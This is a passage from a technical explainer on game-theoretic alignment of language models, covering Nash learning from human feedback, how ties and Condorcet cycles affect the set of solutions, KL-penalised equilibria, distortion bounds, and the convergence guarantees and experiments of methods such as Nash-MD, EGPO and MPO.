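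A tie can also leave many solutions when the responses are not equally good. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B, while 60% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, as in the cycle example. C must have probability zero, because otherwise B would beat the policy. The policy must also not lose to C, which requires 0.2b − 0.6a ≥ 0, where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. A solution can therefore give A with any probability from 0 to 1/4, and B otherwise. If the two majorities were the same size, A's probability could go up to 1/2.

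The solutions closest to always answering B are easier to defend, because B never loses a majority contest, while A loses heavily to C. Every solution in the range has a lowest win rate of exactly one half, so a developer who cares only about the worst case has no reason to prefer one over another. But always answering B wins 60% of contests against C, and the mixture at the other end of the range wins only half. Choosing the solution that also does best against likely opponents would decide between them here, though the objective does not include that step.

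Ties between paraphrases cause less trouble. If the cycle example contains three wordings of B that judges find equally good, every solution still gives A with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/3, and the three wordings can split the remaining 1/2 in any proportions. The total probability of each answer therefore stays the same, whereas an earlier section showed that the same paraphrases change the fitted reward enough to put A first.

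If one response beats both X and Y, a tie between X and Y does not change the solution. Any policy that sometimes gives X or Y has a negative margin against the winning response, so the only solution is to give the winning response every time.

### When there is only one solution

Even without ties, there can be more than one solution. For example, four responses could have the margins below, where each entry is the row response's margin against the column response.

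| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

No two responses tie. Yet the policy with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 0 and 1/4 has a margin of zero against each response, and so does the policy with probabilities 1/2, 0, 1/3 and 1/6. Against response 3, for example, the first policy has a margin of 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0. Both policies are solutions, as are all their mixtures. Halving every margin would not change the solutions, and a population of judges with consistent rankings could then produce the resulting preferences.

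Anyone who reads the solution as a list of winners, as Ma and colleagues do, will get a different list depending on which solution they use. One solution includes response 2 and excludes response 3, while the other does the reverse. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a penalty that makes the solution unique.

The example depends on a coincidence among the margins. To see why, let S be the set of responses that appear in at least one solution. Each solution guarantees a margin of at least zero, so any two solutions have a margin of zero against each other. This margin is an average of the first solution's margins against the responses the second one uses. None of these is negative, so all are zero. Every solution therefore has a margin of zero against every response in S, which gives one linear equation for each response.

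Linear algebra then shows that two different solutions can exist only if a certain polynomial in the margins, called a Pfaffian, is zero for some set with an even number of responses. For two responses the polynomial is simply the margin between them, so the simplest coincidence is a tie. For four responses, the condition is

M(1,2) · M(3,4) − M(1,3) · M(2,4) + M(1,4) · M(2,3) = 0

In the example, this is 0.12 − 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.

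In 1997, Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton published a theorem that rules out such coincidences when the margin between every two different responses is an odd whole number. The game then has exactly one solution. With four responses, each of the polynomial's three terms is a product of two odd numbers, so each is odd, and adding or subtracting three odd numbers cannot give zero. The polynomials for larger sets also have an odd number of terms (15 for six responses, 105 for eight), so the same argument applies.

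Preference margins are fractions, but multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the solutions. If an odd number of judges each give a strict ranking, the number of wins minus the number of losses is odd for every pair, so the theorem applies. It also applies if the number of judgments varies between pairs, as long as each number is odd and every judgment picks a winner. In that case, multiplying the margins by the product of these numbers makes them odd whole numbers.

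The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The margins in the cycle example are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 3, so no scaling makes them all odd, but the solution is still unique. In the four-response example, multiplying by five gives margins of 1, 1, −2, 1, 1 and 3, and the single even margin is enough to allow more than one solution.

The polynomials also explain why multiple solutions are exceptional. Each polynomial is non-zero when the margins are odd whole numbers, so it is not zero everywhere. The margins that make it zero therefore form a surface with no volume, just as a line on a page has no area. A finite set of responses has only finitely many such polynomials, so margins drawn from a continuous distribution would have zero chance of landing on any of these surfaces.

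Real preferences may not behave like random draws. Paraphrases tie because they have the same meaning, and small samples often produce exact ties. If judges are evenly divided between two responses and ten of them must each choose one, they split five to five about 25% of the time. Near-coincidences also matter, because a small change in one preference can move the solution from one end of the range to the other. The table lists the solutions just above, at and just below the coincidence in three examples, with probabilities in the order A, B, C or 1, 2, 3, 4.

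| Example and the preference that changes | One point above | Exact coincidence | One point below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie example: share who prefer A to B | Always A | Any mixture of A and B | Always B |
| A tied with B, B beats C, C beats A: share who prefer A to B | 0.24, 0.73, 0.02 | From 0, 1, 0 to 0.25, 0.75, 0 | Always B |
| Four responses: share who prefer 3 to 4 | 0.51, 0, 0.33, 0.16 | Both solutions and their mixtures | 0.25, 0.50, 0, 0.25 |

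A learned preference model almost never predicts exactly 0.5 for two different responses, so its game will usually have one solution. But if judges are close to a tie, the model's errors determine that solution. Two preference models trained on different samples of the same population could therefore lead to very different policies, even if each has a unique solution.

### When the solution mixes responses

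A single response is a solution exactly when its margin against every other response is zero or more. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a single-response solution exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner (a response that beats every other), and that this winner is then the only solution. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, every solution mixes at least three responses.

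This equivalence does not hold when there are ties. The tie example and the example where B ties with A and beats C have no Condorcet winner, but always answering B is a solution in both. Developers who rely on the game to produce varied answers could therefore still get a model that gives only one.

A Condorcet cycle does not guarantee variety either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, but response 4 beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the solution always gives response 4. Variety depends on whether there is a cycle at the top. In voting theory, the Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, solutions use only responses from this set, a property known as Smith consistency.

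To see why, suppose a solution gives some responses inside the Smith set and some outside it. Let the opponent use the same policy, but with the outside responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add to one. When the solution gives a response from inside the set, the two sides are even on average. When it gives one from outside, it loses on average. The solution therefore loses overall, which contradicts its guaranteed win rate of at least one half. A policy that uses only outside responses can't be a solution either, because it loses to any member of the set. This argument works even if some responses tie, as long as every member of the set strictly beats everything outside it.

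The solution need not include every response in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 1 and 4, and 4 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. All four are in the Smith set because they form a cycle (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1), but the only solution gives 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each and never gives 4. Response 4 beats only response 1, so it wins 4/9 of the time against this mixture.

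Liu and colleagues also estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists, using the same model of random rankings as for cycles. With m labellers and n responses, the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to n raised to the power 1 − m/⌈m/2⌉, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. It therefore falls roughly as 1/√n with three labellers and as 1/n with any even number. They conclude that Nash learning is likely to preserve minority preferences, whereas fully optimising a reward leads to a single response.

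This estimate has the same weakness as the estimate for cycles: it describes small, noisy panels. The population behind the model has a Condorcet winner unless several responses share the top weight, so the mixture would reflect sampling noise more than lasting disagreement. Ties are also a problem when the number of labellers is even. If four labellers split two against two between the best two responses, always giving either one could be a solution.

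### Whether the mixture represents the population

Munos and colleagues argue for diversity using a population of three types of people. Type 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 always prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 always prefers 3 to 2. Each type chooses at random within the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, the solution gives each response a third of the time.

Suppose type 1 makes up 30% of the population and the other two types 35% each. The solution of the game gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.35 each and response 3 with probability 0.30. A fitted reward is slightly higher for response 1 than for the others, so without a penalty the resulting policy always gives response 1. If type 1 instead became slightly more common than the other types, the reward would be highest for response 2, while the solution of the game would barely change. Munos and colleagues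 argue that the game is therefore better aligned with a diverse population and less sensitive to its exact make-up.

The argument holds for this population because no majority is close to an even split. Near a tie, the game is as sensitive to small changes in preferences as a reward is. With two responses and no penalty, raising support for A from 49% to 51% switches the policy from always answering B to always answering A. In both cases, nearly half the population never sees its preferred answer.

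The mixture's probabilities balance the contests between responses, so they match the sizes of the groups only by coincidence. In the example with groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, type 1 is the smallest group, but the response it favours appears 35% of the time, while the response favoured by type 3, a larger group, appears only 30% of the time.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different payoff could make the solution match a target distribution over responses, such as one that reflects the range of opinion. They prove that no smooth, learnable transformation of the preference probabilities can guarantee a unique solution that matches the target, even if preferences follow Bradley–Terry. So although the game can prevent a model from settling on one answer when there is a cycle at the top, it is not a method for proportional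 representation.

### Which changes to the payoff are safe

Shi and colleagues replace the preference probability t in the game with Ψ(t), as the ΨPO family does for fixed opponents. They assume that no two different responses tie and find the exact conditions under which the solution keeps its main properties. For the last two rows of the table, they also assume that Ψ has no jump at one half.

| Property of the solution | Condition on Ψ |
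|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every t below one half, and at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above it |
| Also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | The first condition, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |
| Uses only responses from the Smith set | The first condition, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |

Under the first condition, the first player secures at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent by always giving the Condorcet winner. If the first player ever gives another response, an opponent that always gives the Condorcet winner holds the average payoff below Ψ(1/2). Always giving the winner is therefore the only solution, so the condition is sufficient. Ψ does not have to increase with t, as long as wins and losses stay on the correct sides of Ψ(1/2).

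Log-odds meet all three conditions, so a game based on them stays within the Smith set. Shi and colleagues describe this version as a natural generalisation of standard RLHF, since log-odds are differences in reward when Bradley–Terry holds. A payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers also stays within the Smith set, although it jumps at one half. If there are no ties, every margin under this payoff is 1 or −1, so the solution is unique by the theorem on odd margins.

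Shi and colleagues take these results as evidence that the game is robust to the choice of payoff, but only the set of eligible responses is robust. How often the model gives each response still depends on the payoff. In the cycle example, B's probability is 0.50 with ordinary preference probabilities, 0.53 with log-odds and 0.33 with majority verdicts.

The conditions also apply to errors in a learned preference model, because its predictions can be treated as a transformation of the true probabilities. The third condition then requires the model to be antisymmetric, meaning that its predictions for y over y′ and for y′ over y add to one. Munos and colleagues assume this in their analysis, but Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including theirs, do not guarantee it.

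A small failure of antisymmetry can make the best worst-case policy one that always gives a response most people like less than any alternative. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.7, and all three beat D with probability 0.51. The learned model is accurate except within the cycle, where it predicts 0.6 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, and it gives 0.5 when a response is compared with itself. According to this model, a policy that gives A, B and C equally often has an average score of 0.43 against each of them, while always answering D scores 0.49 against each. The best worst-case policy is therefore to answer D every time.

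If the predictions within a cycle add to more than one, the error goes the other way, and mixing looks better than it is. Suppose there are two cycles of three responses, and every response in the first beats every response in the second with probability 0.51. If the model predicts 0.8 and 0.4 within each cycle, the policy with the best predicted worst-case win rate gives responses from the inferior cycle 42.5% of the time.

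A developer can fix this with little extra compute by running the model on each pair in both orders, then averaging its prediction for y over y′ with one minus its prediction for y′ over y. The result is always antisymmetric. In the first example, this gives the correct probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But averaging cannot correct a prediction that favours the wrong response, and it can turn strong position bias into a false tie.

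### How much average utility the solution guarantees

Gölz and colleagues measure how well a policy satisfies users, which a win rate of one half against every opponent does not show. Their measure is distortion, the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the policy's own average utility. They assume that each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to Bradley–Terry, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number b. Users choose more consistently when b is larger. Utilities can differ completely between users, so the population's preferences can still form cycles.

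They prove that for any maximal lottery

distortion ≤ (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

The limit is about 1.08 for b = 1, 2.53 for b = 5 and 5.00 for b = 10.

The proof replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight-line limit. For a user with utilities u(x) and u(y),

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ b · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y))

where ℓ is the amount by which the preference probability exceeds one half at a utility gap of 1, divided by b. The number 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre and ℓ is its average slope over gaps from 0 to 1. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so ℓ is less than 1/4. If x has the higher utility, the curve lies below the straight line with the steeper slope. If y does, the user's preference against x is at least as strong as the line with the shallower slope implies.

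If x is drawn from a maximal lottery and y from the policy with the highest average utility, the lottery's win rate is at least one half, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side must then also be at least zero on average, so the lottery's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the formula above.

This proof uses only one fact about the lottery, that it wins at least half the time against the best policy. This is true of every maximal lottery, so the bound holds for all of them, and a developer can rely on it without knowing which one training will reach. The bound also holds, with a suitable benchmark, if both players must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference.

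The solutions can still differ in average utility, and the example showing that the bound is tight consists entirely of ties. Let b be 5. About 20% of users give response 1 a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 80% give response 1 a utility of 0 and all others 0.1. The minority chooses response 1 over any other 99% of the time. The majority cares much less and chooses the other response 62% of the time. The two groups balance exactly, so every preference probability is one half and every policy is a maximal lottery. But response 1 has an average utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. Lowering the majority's utilities towards zero and adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties raises the ratio of these averages towards the limit of 2.53.

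If each user answers only one comparison, the data are fair coin flips whichever response the minority favours. No method can find that response more often than guessing would, and guessing almost always misses it when there are many responses. The loss comes from the data, so a better rule for choosing among tied solutions would not help. With two or more comparisons per user, a method could in principle use the links between one person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every majority contest. Maximal lotteries and Borda both meet this condition.

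A fitted reward has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that, without a KL limit, the response with the highest Borda score has a distortion of at most the square of the bound above, or about 6.4 for b = 5. For large b, its worst-case distortion is at least about b, twice that of a maximal lottery. With a KL limit, the worst-case distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in b.

These are worst cases, and the ratio depends on where zero utility is set. If every response gave every user an extra 0.5 and utilities still stayed between 0 and 1, nobody's choices would change, but the distortion would be closer to 1. The result supports the game over a single reward when users disagree, but it does not predict how large the difference would be in practice.

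Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the guarantee is much stronger when users broadly agree. The bound depends on the gap between the average utility users would have if each received their own favourite response and the best average any single policy can achieve. A maximal lottery's average utility falls short of that best average by at most (1/(4ℓ) − 1) times this gap. If everyone has the same favourite, the gap is zero and every maximal lottery achieves the best possible average.

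This suggests dividing users into groups with similar preferences. Suppose half of users give response 1 a utility of 1 and response 2 a utility of 0, and the other half do the opposite. The combined population is tied, every policy is a maximal lottery, and the average utility is always one half. Neither group is tied on its own, so a model that conditions on a user's group can give everyone their favourite response, which doubles the average utility to 1.

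Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that learns one policy for many groups, which may overlap, from a single comparison per user. As the data grow, it matches the limit of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on simulated comparisons and measuring utility with separate ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. A language model can give far more than four answers, and the method needs the developer to name the groups before training.

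## Two models competing with a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the game between two models can have many solutions, and a small change in one preference can move the solution from one end of the range of solutions to the other. A KL penalty on both players leaves exactly one solution. Munos and colleagues also give practical reasons for the penalty. A learned preference model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy, and a developer may want to keep the model near a policy that is already safe.

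Write KL(π, ρ) for the KL divergence of policy π from policy ρ. With a penalty of strength τ, which has the same role as β in earlier sections, the score is

score of π against π′ = win rate of π against π′ − τ · KL(π, reference) + τ · KL(π′, reference)

Each player loses points for its own distance from the reference and gains points for its opponent's. A player cannot change its opponent's distance, so the gain does not affect its best reply. The gain is included so that the two scores add to one. When both players use the same policy, the penalties cancel, so every policy scores one half against itself.

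### Why there is exactly one solution

An earlier section showed that the penalised objective has a single best policy against a fixed opponent. Suppose the game had two symmetric equilibria, one in which both players use π and another in which both use ρ. In the first, π is the only best reply to π and scores one half, so ρ must score less than one half against π. By the same reasoning, π must score less than one half against ρ. But these two scores must add to one, so the game can't have two symmetric equilibria.

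The players can't use different policies at an equilibrium either. Each can score one half by copying the other, so both must score exactly one half. If their policies differed, each player would have two best replies to the same opponent, its current policy and a copy of the opponent's, but the best reply is unique.

An equilibrium exists because each player's score is a concave function of its own policy. Munos and colleagues rely on a version of the minimax theorem for such games. With infinitely many responses, the game with the penalty can have an equilibrium even when the original game has none, as in the earlier example where judges always prefer the longer answer. A best reply gives each response at most exp(1/τ) times its reference probability, so very long answers stay rare and a fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium exists.

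### Assumptions about the policies

The proof needs τ to be positive, but any positive value will do. The KL penalty also limits the players to responses that the reference can give, because the divergence is infinite for a policy that gives any other response. If the reference never gives the answer that judges like best, no positive value of τ will bring that answer into the solution. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider only policies that can give exactly the same responses as the reference. Language models usually give every sequence of words some probability, so they formally meet this condition, though some responses may be too unlikely to matter.

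The set of available policies must also contain every mixture of its members. If the players in the cycle example could only choose "always A", "always B" or "always C", there would be no equilibrium, because all three policies are equally far from the uniform reference, so the penalties cancel, and each policy loses to another. Without mixtures, an equilibrium that does exist may not be unique. If A and B are equally good and equally likely under the reference, and the players can choose only "always A" or "always B", it is an equilibrium for both players to answer A, and also for both to answer B.

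The average of two policies that a neural network can represent may not be a policy it can represent. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a network of a given size has an equilibrium, or that it has only one. The theory also treats each response's probability as a separate number, but in training, a change to one of the network's weights affects many responses to many prompts at once. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) list this as a limitation of their analysis in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*.

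### How the solution treats tied responses

At the equilibrium, the policy is its own best reply. Substituting it for the opponent in the earlier formula for a best reply gives

π*(y) = (reference probability of y) · exp(win rate of y against π* / τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add to one. Because π* appears on both sides, this is an equation to solve and not a direct recipe. Zhou and colleagues use the economists' term for its solution, a quantal response equilibrium.

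If judges treat two responses identically when comparing them with every response, the two have the same win rate against any opponent. The exponential is then the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every τ. In the tie example, the opponent does not affect the gaps between the responses' win rates, so the solution is also the policy that maximises the penalised win rate against the reference.

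Two responses can tie with each other and still change in proportion relative to the reference. In the earlier example, A ties with B, B beats C, and C beats A. B has a higher win rate than A as long as the policy sometimes gives C, so the ratio of B to A is higher in the policy than in the reference.

The formula also gives B the same total probability whether the reference puts all of B's probability on one wording or divides it among three equally good ones. If each wording instead adds to B's probability under the reference, B's total in the solution can rise. Without a penalty, the number of wordings would not affect B's total.

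### Which solution remains as the penalty vanishes

As τ approaches zero, the penalised solution π* approaches the solution of the original game that has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. The proof assumes a finite list of responses, all with positive reference probability, and compares π* with any solution ρ of the original game.

Since π* scores at least one half against every policy,

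win rate of π* against ρ − τ · KL(π*, reference) + τ · KL(ρ, reference) ≥ 1/2

The win rate in this inequality is at most one half, because no policy beats a solution of the original game. The remaining terms must therefore satisfy

KL(π*, reference) ≤ KL(ρ, reference)

At every τ, the penalised solution is thus at least as close to the reference as any solution of the original game. As τ goes to zero, the penalties vanish, so any limit of the penalised solutions wins at least half the time against every opponent and therefore solves the original game. This limit must also be the solution closest to the reference. Only one solution can be closest, because any mixture of solutions is also a solution and the divergence is strictly convex.

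In the tie example, the closest solution gives A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, the same limit as against a fixed opponent. In the cycle example, the original game has only one solution, so the reference does not affect the limit.

In the earlier example with four responses and a range of solutions, the limit with a uniform reference gives the responses probabilities of about 0.377, 0.245, 0.170 and 0.208. All four are positive, even though the solution at each end of the range gives one response zero probability.

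### Whether the reference should decide

Choosing the closest solution is reasonable if the comparisons cover everything the developer wants to change. Judges gave no reason to alter the balance between A and B, so training leaves it unchanged. This also avoids unnecessary changes to abilities that the comparisons did not test.

But the earlier objection to letting the reference determine the split between tied answers still applies. If A and B were equally popular diet advice, one to eat less meat and the other to eat less sugar, a developer could not defend the one-to-three ratio by saying the judges chose it.

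The vanishing penalty can also favour a solution with little to recommend it. When A ties with B, B beats C and C beats A, always answering B is the easiest solution to defend, as the previous section explained. But with a uniform reference, the penalty selects the solution that gives A most often, because that solution is closest to the reference. If the reference gave A very rarely, the penalty would select a solution that also gives A very rarely.

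A developer who dislikes the result can change the reference or add a separate criterion, such as performance against likely opponents. Reducing τ won't help, because the reference still determines the limit.

### Why the final policy has to converge

Training may not reach the unique equilibrium. In the cycle example with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.20, 0.37 and 0.44. The repeated training described earlier, with the latest model as the opponent and a fixed reference, would not settle there, because small departures from the equilibrium grow in this example whenever τ is below about 0.107. The usual remedy is to take smaller training steps.

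Without a KL penalty, simple self-play can circle the equilibrium even with small steps, although the average of all its policies still converges. Game theorists call this average-iterate convergence. In last-iterate convergence, the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

Averaging past policies is easy for a short list of responses, but for a language model, a developer would have to store every past version and choose one at random for each answer. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a thousand versions would take about 14 terabytes, and the developer would have to keep all of them available to users.

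Averaging the models' weights takes far less storage than keeping every model, but it does not average their policies, because a network's probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Munos and colleagues tried using a running average of the weights as the opponent in training. They describe this as approximating play against past policies, and do not prove that it converges.

### Four methods and where they lead

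The four methods below all have guarantees for the final policy, but two are designed to find the penalised solution and two to find a solution of the original game. The guarantees assume exact preference probabilities and a separate parameter for every response.

| Method | Solution it approaches | Guaranteed speed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Divergence at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates | Learning rate shrinks on a set schedule |
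| EGPO | Penalised | Divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update | Learning rate η at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1) for n responses |
| Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) | Original game | Constant factor per update within a stage | Each stage nearly finished before the next |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original game | Constant factor per update after an initial period | Some solution uses every response |

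Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, first moves the current policy slightly towards the reference by taking a weighted geometric average of the two. It then shifts probability towards responses with higher win rates against that average. Because the opponent is a single policy, the developer does not need to store earlier ones.

EGPO takes a trial step, measures each response's win rate against the resulting policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the real step. Looking ahead counters the tendency to circle. With ten responses, τ = 0.1 and a uniform starting policy, EGPO is guaranteed to bring the divergence below 0.01 within about 1,150 updates, each with two steps, while Nash-MD is guaranteed to do so within about 80,000. These are worst-case limits, and either method may be much faster in practice. EGPO's limit also gets worse as the number of responses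 grows, so it is not useful for a language model.

Zhou and colleagues also allow for noise in the estimated win rates. The noise does not change the convergence rate, but it adds an error that further training does not remove. The bound on this error is proportional to the noise variance divided by τ, so the same noise can cause a larger error when the penalty is small.

With a small enough τ, EGPO can also come close to solving the original game. Zhou and colleagues prove that its final policy can have a worst-case win rate within ε/2 of one half if the reference is uniform and τ = ε/(4 log n). To guarantee a win rate of at least 0.49, τ would have to be about 0.0046 with three possible responses, and about 0.000007 with 64-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000. A uniform reference is also unrealistic for language models, since nearly all sequences of tokens are meaningless.

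Wang and colleagues' method, MPO, instead solves a penalised game, makes its solution the new reference, and repeats. Each stage reduces the policy's divergence from the nearest solution of the original game, until the policy reaches one. Their theorem does not give the number of stages required, and later papers differ on the overall speed. Zhou and colleagues list only eventual convergence, while Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, list a number of updates that grows roughly as 1/δ², where δ is twice the allowed shortfall from a worst-case win rate of one half.

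Within each stage of MPO, a stronger penalty speeds up training but lets the policy move less. At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, halving the penalty strength τ when it is already small roughly quadruples the number of updates a stage needs.

Wang and colleagues also write that the equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game is unique, which the tie example contradicts. Chen and colleagues write that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria. That is too strong as a general claim, since a game has more than one equilibrium only when there is an exact tie or another coincidence among the margins.

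### Converging without a penalty

Chen and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights, a method that uses no penalty. It raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its margin against the current policy, and uses the previous round's margins to anticipate the opponent's next move. Earlier researchers proved that it converges at a constant rate when the game has a single solution. Chen and colleagues assume that some solution gives every response a positive probability, instead of assuming that the solution is unique.

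Under this assumption, the policy approaches the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If training starts at the reference, this is also the solution obtained as the penalty shrinks to zero. The theorem applies to the four-response example, so from a uniform start the method would approach the probabilities 0.377, 0.245, 0.170 and 0.208 given above.

The assumption is very restrictive for language models, although Chen and colleagues call it natural. If a solution gives every response positive probability, then every response, even nonsense, must win exactly half the time against that solution. The assumption fails for a prompt with a Condorcet winner. It also fails in the tie example, because no solution gives C positive probability, but the method still works there. A and B always receive the same update and so keep their starting ratio, while C's probability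 falls towards zero.

In cases the theorem doesn't cover, the method can reach a different solution from the one that a vanishing penalty selects. Suppose A ties with B, B beats C, and C beats A. With a uniform reference, the vanishing penalty selects a policy that produces A 25% of the time. Optimistic multiplicative weights, starting from the same uniform policy with a very small learning rate, reaches one that produces A only about 1% of the time. The policy keeps producing C for much of the training, and A's probability falls because A loses to C.

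MPO's result in this example depends on the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty makes each stage a small step and also leads to about 1%, while a very weak one leads to nearly 25%. Two developers could therefore start from the same model, use the same preferences and both solve the original game, yet give users A at very different rates.

The speed guarantee also depends on the probability of the rarest response in the limiting solution. The guaranteed rate after the initial period is proportional to the cube of this probability, and the bound on the length of the initial period contains one divided by its sixth power. With 1,000 responses, the probability is at most 0.001, so the second factor is at least 10¹⁸. This still improves on the earlier analysis, whose constants grow exponentially as the rarest response becomes rarer. Chen and colleagues report that experiments with tabular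 and neural policies support their theory.

### What the experiments measured

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The opponent in training was a geometric average of the current model and the reference. Giving the reference a weight of 0 produces ordinary self-play, and a weight of 1 means training against the fixed reference. A weight of 0.125 did best. The resulting model won 59% of contests against the self-play model, 84% against the one trained only against the reference, and 60% against a model from standard RLHF.

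The RLHF model beat the reference slightly more often than the best Nash-MD model did, 99.0% to 98.2%, so ranking them by win rate against the reference would have reversed their order. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not tune each method separately or intend to show that one was superior. The RLHF model also learned from a reward model, while the others used the same preference model.

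The neural version of Nash-MD differs from the method in the convergence theorem. It takes one gradient step where the theorem requires a full optimisation, and it averages the two models' predictions one token at a time instead of averaging the probabilities of whole answers. The results therefore suggest that a mixed opponent is useful, but they don't test the theorem.

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO more directly, with ten responses and random preferences. Its distance from equilibrium fell at a constant rate, as predicted. The distance for Nash-MD fell and then levelled off because its learning rate was fixed. The single-gradient version of Nash-MD converged only with a strong KL penalty.

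They also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on prompts about safety, with another copy of Gemma as the judge. The table shows win rates for the two best checkpoints of each method.

| Method | Against the reference | Against the two EGPO checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9% and 77.4% | not applicable |
| Nash-MD | 72.8% and 72.9% | 44.0% to 46.7% |
| MPO | 71.9% and 70.2% | 46.9% to 49.4% |
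| Nash-MD, single-gradient version | 55.2% and 55.1% | 25.8% to 26.4% |

EGPO came first, but the test used only 100 prompts, and its lead over MPO is small enough to be chance. The table also shows that some methods had not converged. EGPO and both versions of Nash-MD try to solve the same penalised game with τ = 0.1, which has a single solution if the policies are unrestricted. If all three had reached it, they would have had the same win rate against the reference and won half their contests against each other. The experiment therefore compares how far each method got in ten passes through the data. A higher win rate may also reflect a greater distance from the reference, because the win rates in the table do not include the KL penalty.

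MPO beats Nash-MD, and both beat the reference, so the results fit a single ranking of the three and don't form a cycle. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless read them as evidence of non-transitive preferences, because MPO has a lower win rate against the reference than Nash-MD does.

### What the penalty gives up

The penalised solution always scores at least one half, but the score includes the penalties. Its actual win rate may be lower:

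win rate of π* against π ≥ 1/2 − τ · (KL(π, reference) − KL(π*, reference))

The solution therefore wins at least half the time against any policy that is no further from the reference than it is, but it can win less than half the time against more distant policies. The table shows the penalised solution in the cycle example with a uniform reference, and its lowest win rate against any opponent.

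| τ | A | B | C | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.356 | 0.436 |
| 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.452 |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.437 | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 0.412 | 0.492 |
| 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.352 | 0.497 |
| Approaching zero | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

The losses are small here because the reference gives all three responses equally often. They can be much larger when the reference rarely gives the best answer. Suppose 90% of judges prefer A to B, but the reference gives A once in a thousand answers. At τ = 0.1, the solution gives A about 5% of the time and wins 12% of contests against a model that always answers A. A becomes the more likely answer only when τ is below about 0.058. If the reference gives many good versions of an answer, their combined probability matters, so the problem is worst for answers that the reference rarely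 gives in any wording.

An advantage of the penalty is that the solution changes gradually with the preferences. In the tie example without a penalty, raising the share of judges who prefer A to B from 49% to 51% reverses the policy completely. With τ = 0.25, the same change raises A's probability only from 0.235 to 0.249. With τ = 0.001, the switch is almost as abrupt as without a penalty.

How much the lost guarantee matters depends on how reliable the preference model is. The policies that can beat the penalised solution are far from the reference, where a preference model trained on the reference's responses is least reliable, so a predicted loss to such a policy may be an error. If the developer can collect new judgments on responses from these policies, the preference model becomes more reliable there and the case for a smaller τ is stronger.

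## Games with turns or with more than two players

In the games so far, two models answer at the same time and each gives one response. Researchers have also designed games in which the second model sees the first model's answer before replying, a user chooses among several answers from the same model, or a model competes with several others at once. A policy that is best in one of these games can do badly in another, so a proof that one game has a unique solution does not show whether the original two-player game also has one.

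### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues name their design Stackelberg learning from human feedback, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits before its rival. A leader responds to the prompt, then a follower sees the prompt and the leader's response and gives its own. The leader maximises its win rate against the follower, and the follower minimises the leader's win rate.

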